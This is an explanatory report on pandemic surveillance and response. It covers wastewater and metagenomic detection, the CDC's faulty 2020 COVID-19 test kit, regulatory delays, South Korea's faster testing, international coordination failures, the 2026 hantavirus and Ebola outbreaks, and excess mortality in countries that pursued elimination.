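Even the three days are uncertain. Pekar and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 1,000 infections in Wuhan at the start of 2020. If that is closer to the truth, Wuhan's doctors may have noticed the outbreak sooner than the modelled hospital system would have. Either way, the possible gain is small compared with the 24 days between Zhang's report and the confirmation of human-to-human spread. An alarm from sewage might also have left officials unsure what to do, since it wouldn't have told them whether the disease was mild or severe. Sewage testing can also produce false positives. A stored sample of Spanish wastewater from March 2019 tested positive for the COVID-19 virus, but Pekar and colleagues think the result is unlikely to be valid.

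### Sequencing everything in a sample

The tests in these proposals look for stretches of genetic code shared by known families of viruses. They would have found the COVID-19 virus because coronaviruses are a known family, but they could miss a pathogen from an unfamiliar one. Pathogen-agnostic sequencing, also called metagenomic sequencing, can detect such a pathogen because it reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software then compares samples over time and flags any sequence whose share keeps growing, even if no one has seen it before. *A Novel Coronavirus from Patients with Pneumonia in China, 2019* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Chinese scientists discovered the COVID-19 virus by using the first step, sequencing, on samples from patients in Wuhan.

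A virus is much easier to find in a sick patient's lungs than in a city's sewage. Suppose that when 1% of people have a new virus, one genetic fragment in ten million in the sewage comes from it. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments will see about 100 from the virus, but only about 10 when 0.1% of people have it. To detect an outbreak at a tenth of the size, the laboratory has to read about ten times as many fragments. If infections double every three days, that gives about ten days' more warning, and another ten days would require another tenfold increase. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why cost limits how early this method can detect a fast outbreak. Liu and colleagues wrote that, as of 2023, groups had run occasional pilots to detect new pathogens in hospitals, wastewater and air travel, but nobody had done so at scale. The US administration had proposed spending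 $5.3 billion on early warning and real-time monitoring over seven to ten years.

### Undetected spread in the United States and Europe

Laboratories outside China knew what to look for from 11 January, but the virus still spread undetected for weeks. Until 27 February, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to concentrate tests on people who had travelled to affected areas or had contact with a known patient. Over six weeks under this guidance, the country confirmed 59 cases, all in these two groups. Such testing could hardly have found cases in anyone else, and a shortage of working tests made the guidance hard to relax.

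In *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington State*, Bedford, Greninger and colleagues (2020) analysed 346 virus genomes collected in the state between 20 February and 15 March. Of these, 293 belonged to one closely related group, which had probably been spreading around Seattle for four to six weeks before doctors found the first local case on 28 February. The team estimated from the genomes that infections doubled every 3.4 days, fast enough to grow 300-fold in four weeks. A separate simulation with slower growth gave about 400 infections by 1 March, with a range of 80 to 1,300.

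In eastern France, the outbreak may have gone undetected for about a month. *Hospital and Population-Based Evidence for COVID-19 Early Circulation* (Gerbaud, Guiguet-Auclair et al., 2020) draws on a survey of households around Mulhouse and the records of a local emergency department. Possible COVID-19 cases rose above the expected background on 26 January in the survey and on 29 January in the hospital records. The region's first official case came on 26 February and the local alert on 3 March. From late January, a growing share of patients with flu symptoms tested negative for flu, a pattern someone could have noticed at the time.

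This evidence is suggestive at best. Families filled in the survey from late April, doctors identified the early hospital cases without a test for the virus, and influenza was circulating too. The hospital threshold was only 1.2 cases a day, and the count fell back below it for most of February. Some spread in late January is plausible, but officials could hardly have closed a region on a signal that weak.

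Other indirect signals would have been less useful at the time than they seem in hindsight. In *Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19*, Dai and Wang (2020) point to an unusual rise in flu-like illness across China in November and December 2019. Perhaps nine people had the new virus at the start of December, so the virus can't have caused much of that rise. They also found a spike in web searches for "SARS" on 31 December, but by then the leaked notices had spread widely on Chinese social media.

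Even with the right test, surveillance could miss the virus if it covered too few people. Lombardy, in northern Italy, had a network of 165 doctors who took swabs from patients with flu-like illness and cared for 2.2% of the population. In *When the COVID-19 Pandemic Surges during Influenza Season*, Galli, Pellegrinelli and colleagues (2021) tested all the winter's swabs for the new virus, including stored ones. None from before March was positive, although doctors had found the region's first local case on 20 February. A week after the first positive swab, 71% of the samples contained the virus. European guidelines later recommended that such networks cover at least 4% of the population. If an outbreak doubles every three days, doubling the coverage means finding it about three days sooner.

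## Why testing did not scale in time

In February 2020, most American laboratories had no usable test for the virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed a test within weeks of receiving the genome, but it gave false signals in many of the laboratories that received it. Emergency rules then stopped other laboratories from using their own tests.

### How the CDC's test worked and why it failed

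A PCR (polymerase chain reaction) test copies a chosen stretch of genetic code until there is enough of it to detect. The COVID-19 virus stores its genes as RNA, so an enzyme first converts them into DNA. Two short pieces of DNA, called primers, attach to the chosen stretch, one at each end, and another enzyme copies what lies between them. Each round of heating and cooling roughly doubles the number of copies, so 40 rounds could in principle turn one copy into about a trillion. A third piece, called the probe, attaches between the primers and carries a dye that glows when the enzyme copies that stretch.

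The CDC's kit contained three sets of primers and probes. Two of them, N1 and N2, matched only the new virus. The third, N3, also matched related coronaviruses, in case the new virus mutated. A sample counted as positive only if all three sets glowed. If only one or two did, the laboratory had to repeat the test and, if the result was the same, contact the CDC about sending the sample there. A fault in a single set could therefore make the kit useless, because every negative sample would look inconclusive.

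Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) reported the CDC's own investigation in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*. When they ran the original kit on water that contained no viral material, N3 glowed in 97% of the reactions and N1 in 2%. A synthetic piece of the virus's code had contaminated N1, probably during quality checks of the bulk material. N3 had a design flaw that let the end of its probe stick to the end of one of its primers. The enzyme then copied the pair and released the dye. In freshly made material this happened in only 0.5–2% of reactions, which may be why early checks missed it. An FDA official who inspected the laboratories in February had judged the design sound and blamed contamination alone.

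The CDC laboratory in charge of the test was poorly equipped to make one for the whole country. It had two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000, according to *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The laboratory did research and had no procedures for manufacturing kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. Staff used roughly four versions of the quality control procedures, and the CDC shipped the kits before it had finished checking them.

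The CDC began sending out test kits on 5 February. By the 10th, ten public health laboratories had reported problems, and by the 12th, 26 had. The CDC began to consider workarounds on the 15th, but laboratories had to wait until the 26th for permission to ignore N3, the set that had disabled most of the kits. N3 added very little to the test. When CDC scientists reanalysed 2,437 specimens using only N1 and N2 in *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel*, every positive and negative result stayed the same. At the growth rate that Bedford and colleagues estimated around Seattle, infections would have multiplied about 26-fold in the 16 days between the first reports and the workaround.

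### The emergency rule that blocked substitutes

Hospital and commercial laboratories in the United States often develop tests for their own use. Sarata (2021), in *Early Development and Regulation of Diagnostic Testing for COVID-19*, explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long claimed authority over these tests but has usually chosen not to enforce its rules against them. On 4 February the health secretary declared that the emergency justified using unapproved COVID-19 tests. The declaration allowed the FDA to authorise tests on weaker evidence than usual, and the agency authorised the CDC's kit the same day. Although this procedure was meant to make tests available faster, it also required laboratories to get authorisation for their own COVID-19 tests, when in ordinary times they could generally have used a new test without FDA review.

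Getting authorisation was slow. Laboratories had to show that their tests worked, but until mid- to late March most developers had little access to the patient samples or other material they needed for this. Keith Jerome, director of the University of Washington's virology laboratory, recalled that a colleague emailed the FDA his data and then had to post a paper copy too, according to RAPS's *FDA opens path for states to regulate COVID-19 tests*. Many laboratories didn't know they could apply.

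The FDA was slow to see the problem. HHS OIG's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) found that the agency dealt with the CDC as the kit's developer and had little contact with the laboratories using it. The FDA assumed that dozens of these laboratories were testing, but when it asked the CDC on 21 February, after seeing press reports, it learned that only seven were. The CDC assured the FDA that these seven and the CDC's own laboratory in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs. This assurance was easier to believe because the CDC's narrow criteria for who should be tested kept demand low.

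On 29 February the FDA began letting qualified laboratories use a test once they had validated it and notified the agency, with 15 business days to apply for authorisation. Only seven laboratories gave notice in the first week, but 65 had done so by late March and 245 by 11 May. The slow start suggests that the earlier policy was only part of the problem and that the lack of samples was another. Outside contractors making the CDC's kit increased supply faster, releasing more than a million tests by the end of the first week of March and more than 10 million by the end of the third.

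Dropping the authorisation requirement altogether let some unreliable tests onto the market. On 16 March the FDA allowed companies to sell antibody tests, which show past infection, without authorisation. By the end of April, 164 commercial products were on the market, and in May the agency began to require applications again.

### What South Korea had changed after MERS

South Korea also authorised its first COVID-19 test on 4 February, but a private company had made it. Three days later, 47 medical institutions were using authorised kits, and national capacity had risen from 2,000 tests a day to 20,000. Park, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, attribute this speed to lessons from 2015, when one traveller brought in MERS, another coronavirus disease, and 186 people caught it. They work for the country's disease control agency and so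 are assessing their employer's performance, but the dates support their account.

In 2015 South Korea had no approved MERS kits for private laboratories. Hospitals had to rely on products meant for research, and officials lost time working out which ones were safe and accurate. The government then created an emergency authorisation procedure and a standing forum with private experts. It also raised the budget for contagious diseases from $58 million to $135 million in 2016 and spent about half of that on research and development, according to Sora Lee's *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* (2020). Getting private laboratories testing took about 60 days for Zika in 2016, when the new procedure was first tried, and 10 days for COVID-19.

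South Korean officials decided to bring in private laboratories when the country had only four confirmed patients. They invited about 20 companies to a meeting, published the agency's own test method on 29 January, and compared each company's kit with it. Hospitals had to complete training and pass a proficiency test before they could take part. South Korea kept these checks and still approved several suppliers early. It authorised a second company's kit on 12 February and had four approved makers by 27 February.

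A country with several suppliers is less likely to be left without a working test. If a new kit has a 20% chance of failing when laboratories start to use it, the chance of having no working test is 20% with one supplier, 4% with two and 0.16% with four. This assumes that the failures are independent, which they wouldn't be if every company copied the same faulty design or ran out of the same chemical. But even two suppliers would probably have spared the United States most of its three-week delay.

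The test that the WHO distributed might have been a ready alternative to the American kit. HHS OIG notes that US approval rules influenced the CDC's decision not to use it, as did the fact that the CDC was developing its own test at the same time. South Korea also had its own manufacturers and had already used the same PCR technique in its Zika tests, advantages that other countries could not quickly copy. Park and colleagues expect that the response to a threat with no such precedent would take longer.

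The early gap in testing per head between South Korea and the United States was very large. On 7 February, South Korea had capacity for about 390 tests per million people per day. By 29 February, the United States had tested only a few hundred people in total, according to a newspaper report that Sarata quotes, or roughly one to three per million. South Korea had begun testing about 9,000 members of a single church in Daegu on 20 February, and by 8 May it had tested 654,863 people, or about 12,600 per million. The United States had released 10 million tests by the third week of March, or about 30,000 per million. Laboratories hadn't yet used all of them, but the figure suggests that the country lacked time more than manufacturing capacity.

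### Why a fast test can beat an accurate one

More tests did not always produce useful results. American patients waited an average of 4.0 days for a result in April 2020 and still waited 2.7 days in September, according to *COVID-19 Tests Gone Rogue* (2021). Waits grow quickly once a laboratory receives more samples than it can process. At 10% over capacity, results take two days longer after 20 days. English laboratories built up such a backlog in late April 2020, when the government began testing large numbers of people without symptoms in residential facilities. *SARS-CoV-2 screening* modelled the effect with data from a Cambridge laboratory and found that testing slightly fewer people than the laboratory could handle prevented more infections than overloading it.

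Rapid antigen tests detect the virus's proteins and give a result in minutes, without the wait for a laboratory, but they need much more virus in the sample than PCR does. Larremore, Wilder and colleagues (2021), in *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening*, modelled how much this matters. In their model, PCR detects the virus from about 1,000 copies of its RNA per millilitre and a rapid test from about 100,000, while people become infectious only above about a million. Early in an infection, the amount of virus probably rises from the PCR threshold to the rapid-test threshold in about a day. PCR can therefore find an infection about a day sooner, but that doesn't help if the laboratory takes two days to report it. Late in an infection, most of the extra cases that PCR finds are people who are no longer infectious.

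In the researchers' example, a person takes a test two days after the amount of virus in their body peaks. If they get the result immediately and isolate, this prevents 65% of their total infectiousness over the infection. If the result takes two days, isolating prevents only 31%. When the researchers simulated 10,000 people who took a test every week and got immediate results, total infectiousness fell by 62% to 66%, with little difference between the two kinds of test.

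Frequent testing can also make up for tests that miss many cases. *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening* simulated an 80-day term at a college with 5,000 students, 10 of them infected at the start.

| Test and frequency | Infections over the term |
|---|---|
| Finds 70% of infections, every day | 162 |
| Finds 70% of infections, every 3 days | 379 |
| Finds 90% of infections, every week | 1,118 |
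| Finds 70% of infections, every week | 1,840 |
| Testing only students with symptoms | 4,970 |

Using the less sensitive test every three days leads to about a third as many infections as using the better test weekly. But the less sensitive test in this model gives a false positive for 2% of healthy people, so testing 5,000 students daily would produce about 100 false positives a day at first. Larremore and colleagues' population simulations also assume that everyone takes the tests and that those who test positive isolate, which is optimistic for a city. Their argument applies to screening, and a doctor choosing a treatment for one very ill patient still has good reason to prefer PCR.

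Regulators had long judged tests mainly as tools for doctors, with PCR as the standard, and Larremore and colleagues say this held back the use of cheaper, faster tests. The FDA didn't authorise a rapid test for use entirely at home until November 2020, according to Harvard Chan School's *Frequent rapid testing could turn national COVID-19 tide within weeks*.

### Capacity that disappears between waves

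By 2021 Americans could buy rapid tests in shops, but demand fell as people got vaccinated, and manufacturers cut production. When Omicron spread that winter, shops ran out. Cutting production had made commercial sense, since an idle production line costs money every month and earns it back only if another wave comes. Most of the benefit of spare capacity goes to others, so companies will keep too little of it unless a government pays for it or guarantees to buy a minimum number of tests. South Korea's laboratory capacity, by contrast, kept growing and reached about 850,000 tests a day by February 2022.

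Allowing companies to sell tests also wasn't enough to create a market. In March 2020 the FDA let commercial manufacturers sell diagnostic tests before authorisation, but few did. One that tried told the HHS Office of Inspector General that insurers wouldn't pay for an unauthorised test.

The arrangements in place since then mostly concern permission and quality. FDA's *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests* (2025) lists what the agency will weigh before allowing unauthorised tests in a future emergency: how urgently the public needs them, their benefits and risks, whether enough authorised alternatives are available, and what could limit the harm from false results. This would probably help laboratories press the agency sooner, but the guidance is not binding, sets no deadline for a decision, and does nothing to keep production lines open.

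Before releasing its next COVID-19 test, which also detected influenza, the CDC had experts from outside the design team review it and tried it in three public health laboratories. Such a trial might well have exposed the faults in the 2020 kit. HHS OIG also recommended that the CDC adopt written procedures for developing test kits, but a May 2026 copy of federal oversight records still listed that recommendation as open. Formal arrangements do not guarantee success, however. The FDA, the CDC and the agency that certifies laboratories had already set up a joint task force to help laboratories use new tests in an emergency, and COVID-19 was the first emergency it handled, according to HHS OIG.

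## Where governments failed to coordinate

The CDC and the FDA both answered to the US president, but no one had that kind of authority over countries. Whoever acted first usually bore most of the burden, while others got most of the benefit. A local official who reported an outbreak risked their career, and a government that shared its masks risked running out.

### Why Chinese officials held information back

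On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan made Li Wenliang, the eye doctor who had passed on the laboratory report, sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. Ai Fen's hospital reprimanded her as well. The same day, China's National Health Commission told laboratories to publish nothing about the virus without permission and to hand over or destroy their samples.

Local officials in Wuhan had reasons to keep quiet. Their careers depended on superiors who might blame them for an outbreak, and if the outbreak had faded on its own, an official who stayed silent would have lost nothing. The city and its province also held their annual political meetings between 6 and 17 January, when Wuhan reported almost no new cases. The mayor later said on state television that he had needed approval from above to release information.

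National governments also have a reason not to report outbreaks, because other countries may respond by closing their borders. When scientists in southern Africa reported Omicron in November 2021, many governments banned flights from the region within days, although the variant had already spread elsewhere. South Africa had shared the information promptly, and the bans kept tourists away during its peak season.

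### The WHO's limited powers and the lost month

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency. According to *Covid-19*, the 2021 report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, the WHO instead learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from the ProMED post, an email from Taiwan's disease control agency, and the public bulletin from Wuhan, which the WHO's China office spotted. The WHO asked for more information on 1 January, and on 3 January it formally requested verification and received details of 44 cases.

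The WHO could do little to check the information it received. It can't enter a country without permission, and it might lose the access it has if it criticises a government publicly. On 14 January 2020, it repeated on social media that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission. The Panel later proposed letting the WHO send investigators quickly and publish their findings without delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021).

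Governments had chosen some of the limits on the WHO's power to act. After SARS, they agreed on stronger duties to share information, but they also set new conditions that the WHO's director-general must meet before acting on an emergency, including consulting a committee of outside experts. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split about evenly on whether to declare an emergency. Some members thought too few cases had appeared abroad, and several wanted an intermediate level of alert, which the regulations didn't offer. The director-general declared an emergency on 30 January, when 18 countries outside China had confirmed a total of 98 cases.

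The Panel thought the declaration should have come at the first meeting, eight days earlier, according to Medical Brief. That is a long time in an exponential outbreak, but most governments hardly reacted even when the declaration came on 30 January. The Panel described February 2020 as "a lost month" and criticised countries in its summary for waiting to see what happened instead of trying to contain the virus. An earlier declaration would probably have achieved little unless governments had also taken it more seriously.

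Waiting was politically safer because restrictions would have hurt businesses immediately, before voters could see any local outbreak, and a minister whose precautions worked might have looked alarmist. The regulations also treated travel restrictions as a last resort. Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021) explains that the Panel judged the pandemic preventable because several countries that acted straight after the declaration had few deaths. Their record is good evidence that other countries could have prevented many deaths, but weaker evidence that anyone could still have stopped the pandemic, since the virus was probably already spreading undetected on several continents by then.

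### Competition for masks and ventilators

When governments acted, they often competed with each other for medical supplies. China, which made about half of the world's face masks, kept its own early in 2020 and bought large quantities abroad. In early March, Germany banned exports of protective equipment and France requisitioned its stocks of masks. Italy, which then had Europe's worst outbreak, asked other members of the European Union for equipment and at first received none. By late April, the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports, mostly of medical supplies, because of the pandemic.

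Each export ban made sense for the government that imposed it, because voters were unlikely to forgive a minister for exporting masks that local nurses needed. But a ban keeps masks in the countries that make them, which may not be where the outbreak is worst. Competition for supplies also raised prices. The UK's National Audit Office found that the government spent £12.5 billion on protective equipment between February and July 2020, and that the same items would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices.

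American states also competed with each other for medical equipment. On 16 March President Trump told governors to try to get ventilators and other equipment themselves. Federal agencies then bought from the same suppliers and sometimes outbid the states. Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, compared buying equipment to bidding on eBay against every other state.

States could have saved money by sharing equipment, because their outbreaks peaked at different times. Suppose two states each need 1,000 ventilators, but two months apart. They need 2,000 if each buys its own, but only 1,000 if the first state passes its machines to the second. In April 2020 California, Oregon and Washington did send ventilators to New York once their own outbreaks looked manageable. But a governor who lends ventilators risks a second wave arriving before they come back. A national stockpile avoids that problem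 if it is large enough.

Hurried buying was wasteful as well as expensive. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's July 2026 procurement report put the waste at almost £10 billion of the about £14.9 billion spent (Krol, *Pharmacists having to procure their own pandemic PPE*, 2026). The wasted money went on protective equipment that was defective or never used (The Irish Times, *UK wasted €11bn on defective or unused PPE during pandemic*, 2026). Officials had also processed offers from ministers' contacts faster than others. The Inquiry called this "misguided" and wants the government to keep a pool of officials trained in emergency buying (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry*, 2026).

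### Unclear responsibility within countries

In the United States, the states hold most public health powers, while the federal government controls the borders, authorises tests and manages the national stockpile, so each could blame the other for shortages. Leadership of the federal response also changed quickly. The health secretary ran it from late January, the vice-president took over in late February, and the federal disaster agency began to lead operations in mid-March.

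The UK has four governments, and the devolved governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are largely responsible for health in their own nations. In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the response of all four was often "too little, too late" and that the devolved governments had relied too heavily on the UK government to lead. They had some reason to do so, because the UK Treasury controlled most of the money needed to support people who couldn't work, and a small government that acted alone would have taken all the blame if it was wrong.

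The Inquiry also found that the UK health department had given "misleading assurances" about how well prepared the country was, according to Civil Service World. The FDA had similarly trusted the CDC's assurance about testing. In both cases, officials relied on an organisation's own account of work it was responsible for. The Inquiry says that by the time the UK government first considered a compulsory lockdown, it was too late to avoid one. That judgement is open to dispute, since infections may already have been falling when the lockdown began. Even if it is wrong, there is still evidence that ministers misunderstood how prepared they were.

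### Warnings and exercises before 2020

*Covid-19* counts 16 reports on pandemic preparedness by at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since the 2009 influenza pandemic. Governments never carried out most of their recommendations. Screening and isolation had worked well against SARS because people didn't infect others until several days after their symptoms began. Experts knew that a virus that spread before symptoms would be much more dangerous.

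In 2016, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa, staff at the US National Security Council wrote a 69-page playbook for new outbreaks. It set out the questions officials should ask at each stage and which agencies should answer them, and it listed new coronaviruses as a possible threat. The next administration didn't follow it. In 2019 the health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise simulating an influenza pandemic that began in China. The department found, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic, that participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge.

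The UK tested its plans in October 2016 with Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". According to the National Audit Office, the government considered that it had fully dealt with only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons by the time of COVID-19. Many of the staff who would have done the work had been busy preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. In its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had planned for influenza, assumed they couldn't stop it spreading, and concentrated on coping with the deaths.

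Supplies had also run down. The United States distributed about 85 million high-filtration masks from its stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and did not replace most of them. In early 2020 the stockpile held roughly 12 million, while officials thought a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion. The UK's stockpile contained no gowns, although scientific advisers had recommended them in 2019. Radio Canada International's *The world is unfit to prevent another pandemic* (2021) reports that Canada had dismantled its early warning system.

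Formal readiness scores hid these gaps. Countries rated their own readiness at an average of 64 out of 100, and the Global Health Security Index, an independent ranking, put the United States first. According to the Panel, none of the main measures predicted which countries would do well. The Panel suggests that the measures gave too little weight to political leadership, trust and the ability to act quickly. One of its comparisons uses deaths reported in the first 50 days after a country's first death. Countries with few tests would have missed many of these deaths, so the comparison is poor evidence that preparation was useless, but a high score clearly didn't guarantee a good response.

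### Why preparedness is underfunded

The economic case for preparing was strong even before COVID-19. In 2016 an international commission proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness and estimated that pandemics could cost more than $6 trillion over the 21st century, or about $60 billion a year. On those figures, the spending would pay for itself if it reduced the losses by 7.5%. For comparison, the 2015 MERS outbreak cost South Korea alone about $3.6 billion in lost tourism and response spending.

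The political case for preparing is much weaker. Suppose the chance of a severe pandemic is 2% a year. A government that stockpiles masks then has a 92% chance of seeing no pandemic in a four-year term, and the masks may expire before anyone needs them. If the spending does stop an outbreak early, voters may conclude that the danger was never serious. Much of the benefit also goes to other countries. Spending after a disaster addresses a problem that everyone can see.

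Cygnus exposed weaknesses, but most of them remained. The government kept the report from the public until October 2020, so nobody outside government could press officials to act on it. The Panel recommends regular drills followed by immediate fixes, but publishing the results and tracking the fixes would probably help more than holding extra exercises. The UK government now has a public dashboard for this purpose, described in the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025).

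### Genome sharing and joint clinical trials

Scientists often coordinated better than governments did. Two days after Zhang Yongzhen's team posted the virus's genome on 11 January, the WHO published a test protocol from researchers in Berlin. Sharing a genome takes almost no effort and brings scientific credit, and only one team has to decide to do it. But Zhang posted the genome without official permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification".

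Clinical trials required much more cooperation. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a drug cuts deaths from 25% to 20%, a trial needs roughly 1,100 patients in each group, far more than one hospital can usually recruit. The UK's RECOVERY trial therefore used one simple protocol in about 175 hospitals. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and by mid-June had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The WHO's Solidarity trial recruited more than 11,000 patients in 30 countries and found that four other treatments, including hydroxychloroquine, had little or no effect on deaths in hospital.

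Many hospitals elsewhere ran their own trials, which were often too small to give an answer. British doctors had reason to join the larger trial because the country's chief medical officers asked them to and the National Health Service already connected their hospitals. They gave up little by joining except the chance to lead a separate study, which is much less than a government gives up when it exports its masks.

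### Reforming the rules

WHO member states amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments create a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", above the existing one. The divided committee of January 2020 had wanted a level below the existing one, so the new level would have done little to settle its disagreement. The amendments also don't allow the WHO to investigate inside a country without that country's consent.

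The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's members vote, adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Reuters' *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen sharing dispute* (2026) explains that the agreement can't take effect without an annex on pathogen sharing. Under this annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The dispute dates back to at least 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO because companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesia couldn't afford. The unequal supply of COVID-19 vaccines made the fear of sharing samples but going without vaccines more credible.

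Developing countries want companies and laboratories to sign binding contracts when they get access to a pathogen (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, *WHA79*, 2026). A country that shares a sample immediately, without a contract, could then wait months for a vaccine, but requiring contracts might force scientists to settle legal terms before starting urgent work. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. In September they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). They now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

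The United States won't be among them. It rejected the amended regulations in 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026. Its departure removes the WHO's largest funder and leaves the country that does the most medical research without a vote on how the new rules develop.

### The outbreaks of 2026

Two outbreaks soon tested the system. On 2 May 2026, WHO received a report of severe respiratory illness on a cruise ship carrying 147 people. WHO's *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026) describes how countries cooperated to evacuate patients, isolate them and identify the cause as Andes virus, a hantavirus that occasionally spreads between people. WHO's *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations* (2026) reports 13 cases and three deaths, and says health authorities followed every identified contact for 42 days without finding further cases.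 Coordination worked, but the task was fairly easy because the virus spreads poorly between people and the ship had a passenger list.

Ebola was a much harder test. In April, four health workers died within four days in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining town in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (2026), a column by Mukesh Kapila, calls such a cluster a classic warning sign, because malaria and typhoid kill patients but rarely the people caring for them. An alert reached the WHO on 5 May, but laboratories didn't confirm Ebola until 15 May. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) reports 246 suspected cases by then, more than when any earlier Ebola outbreak was announced. The most widely available tests in the DRC didn't reliably detect this species, Bundibugyo virus, and samples had to travel to the capital.

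The WHO declared an international emergency two days after the Ebola outbreak was confirmed, far sooner than it did for COVID-19 in 2020, but that didn't bring the outbreak under control. By 2 December the DRC had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Health workers were following up 79% to 84% of contacts each week, below the target of 95%. Confirmed cases had grown from 321 on 1 June, doubling about every five weeks, so officials had much more time between doublings than with COVID-19.

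Uganda stopped the same virus. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye et al., 2026) reports that the country's health system detected the outbreak six days after the first infected traveller crossed the border, when a community leader raised the alarm. Officials appointed someone to run the response within three hours of confirming the first case, and completed all the early measures within two days. By 8 July there were 20 confirmed cases, 15 from the DRC and five from spread within Uganda. If officials found every infection, each case infected an average of 0.25 other people.

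Many of the review's authors work for Uganda's health ministry, but the low number of local infections supports its positive verdict. The review credits emergency centres, mobile laboratories, trained teams and stored supplies that the country had built up over nearly two decades of similar outbreaks. Uganda also had advantages that year, including an informal warning from across the border and mostly imported cases. The DRC had dealt with 16 earlier Ebola outbreaks, so experience alone can't explain the difference. Armed conflict and displacement made it harder to trace contacts there, though Kapila argues that the evidence doesn't support blaming conflict for most of the failure.

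The role of American aid cuts is also unclear. Critics blame them for weakening surveillance, while others point to the remote location or to delays at the WHO. Foreign donors, including the United States, quickly promised help once the outbreak was public, but within a week their pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million, according to Africa's disease control agency.

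## Countries that kept the virus out until vaccines arrived

Because governments coordinated so poorly, a country that wanted to avoid the pandemic had to rely largely on its own border. A few adopted an elimination strategy, driving local transmission to zero and keeping the virus out. They are the pandemic's closest test of delay as a strategy, because they held the virus off, built defences and then let it in. This was a gamble, since nobody knew in early 2020 whether a vaccine would work or how long it would take.

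Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, compare lockdowns used to eliminate the virus to a circuit breaker. These lockdowns last a few weeks, until nobody is passing the virus on, and people can then go back to normal life without an immediate resurgence. Under mitigation, which aims only to slow the virus, a government has to keep tightening and loosening restrictions for as long as the virus circulates.

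New Zealand and Australia made almost everyone who arrived spend 14 days in a quarantine facility, usually a hotel. New Zealand kept its border at the strictest level on a widely used index for 709 days, from March 2020 to February 2022. The virus escaped from quarantine several times in both countries. But each escape began with a few cases, so contact tracers had a manageable number of people to find, and officials could add mass testing and a lockdown if tracing fell behind. New Zealand acted earlier than Australia and spent less time in lockdown.

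Taiwan began restricting arrivals on 23 January 2020 and needed no lockdown in the first two years. It let many travellers quarantine at home and used their phones to check that they stayed there. It also made its own masks, so it did not have to compete for imports.

### Excess deaths before and after reopening

The table's first column of figures comes from *Estimating excess mortality in high-income countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* (De Nicola and Kauermann, 2023). The other two come from *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which does not cover Taiwan or Hong Kong.

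| Place | Excess in 2020–21, as % of expected deaths | Excess per 100,000 people, 2020–22 | Excess per 100,000 people, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | −7.2% | −21 | −35 |
| Australia | −7.2% | 81 | 158 |
| Taiwan | −6.8% | – | – |
| Hong Kong | −5.9% | – | – |
| Sweden | −1.4% | 131 | 169 |
| United Kingdom (later columns: England and Wales) | +5.6% | 268 | 366 |
| United States | +15.6% | 405 | 431 |

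The two studies define expected deaths differently. De Nicola and Kauermann assume that people of each age would have kept dying at the average rate for 2015 to 2019, while Chen and colleagues extend the trend of those years. Where death rates had been falling, as in Australia, the first method gives a higher number of expected deaths and therefore a smaller excess. The countries' ranking is more reliable than the size of each country's excess. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that adjusting for age hardly changed the rankings for 2020 to 2022.

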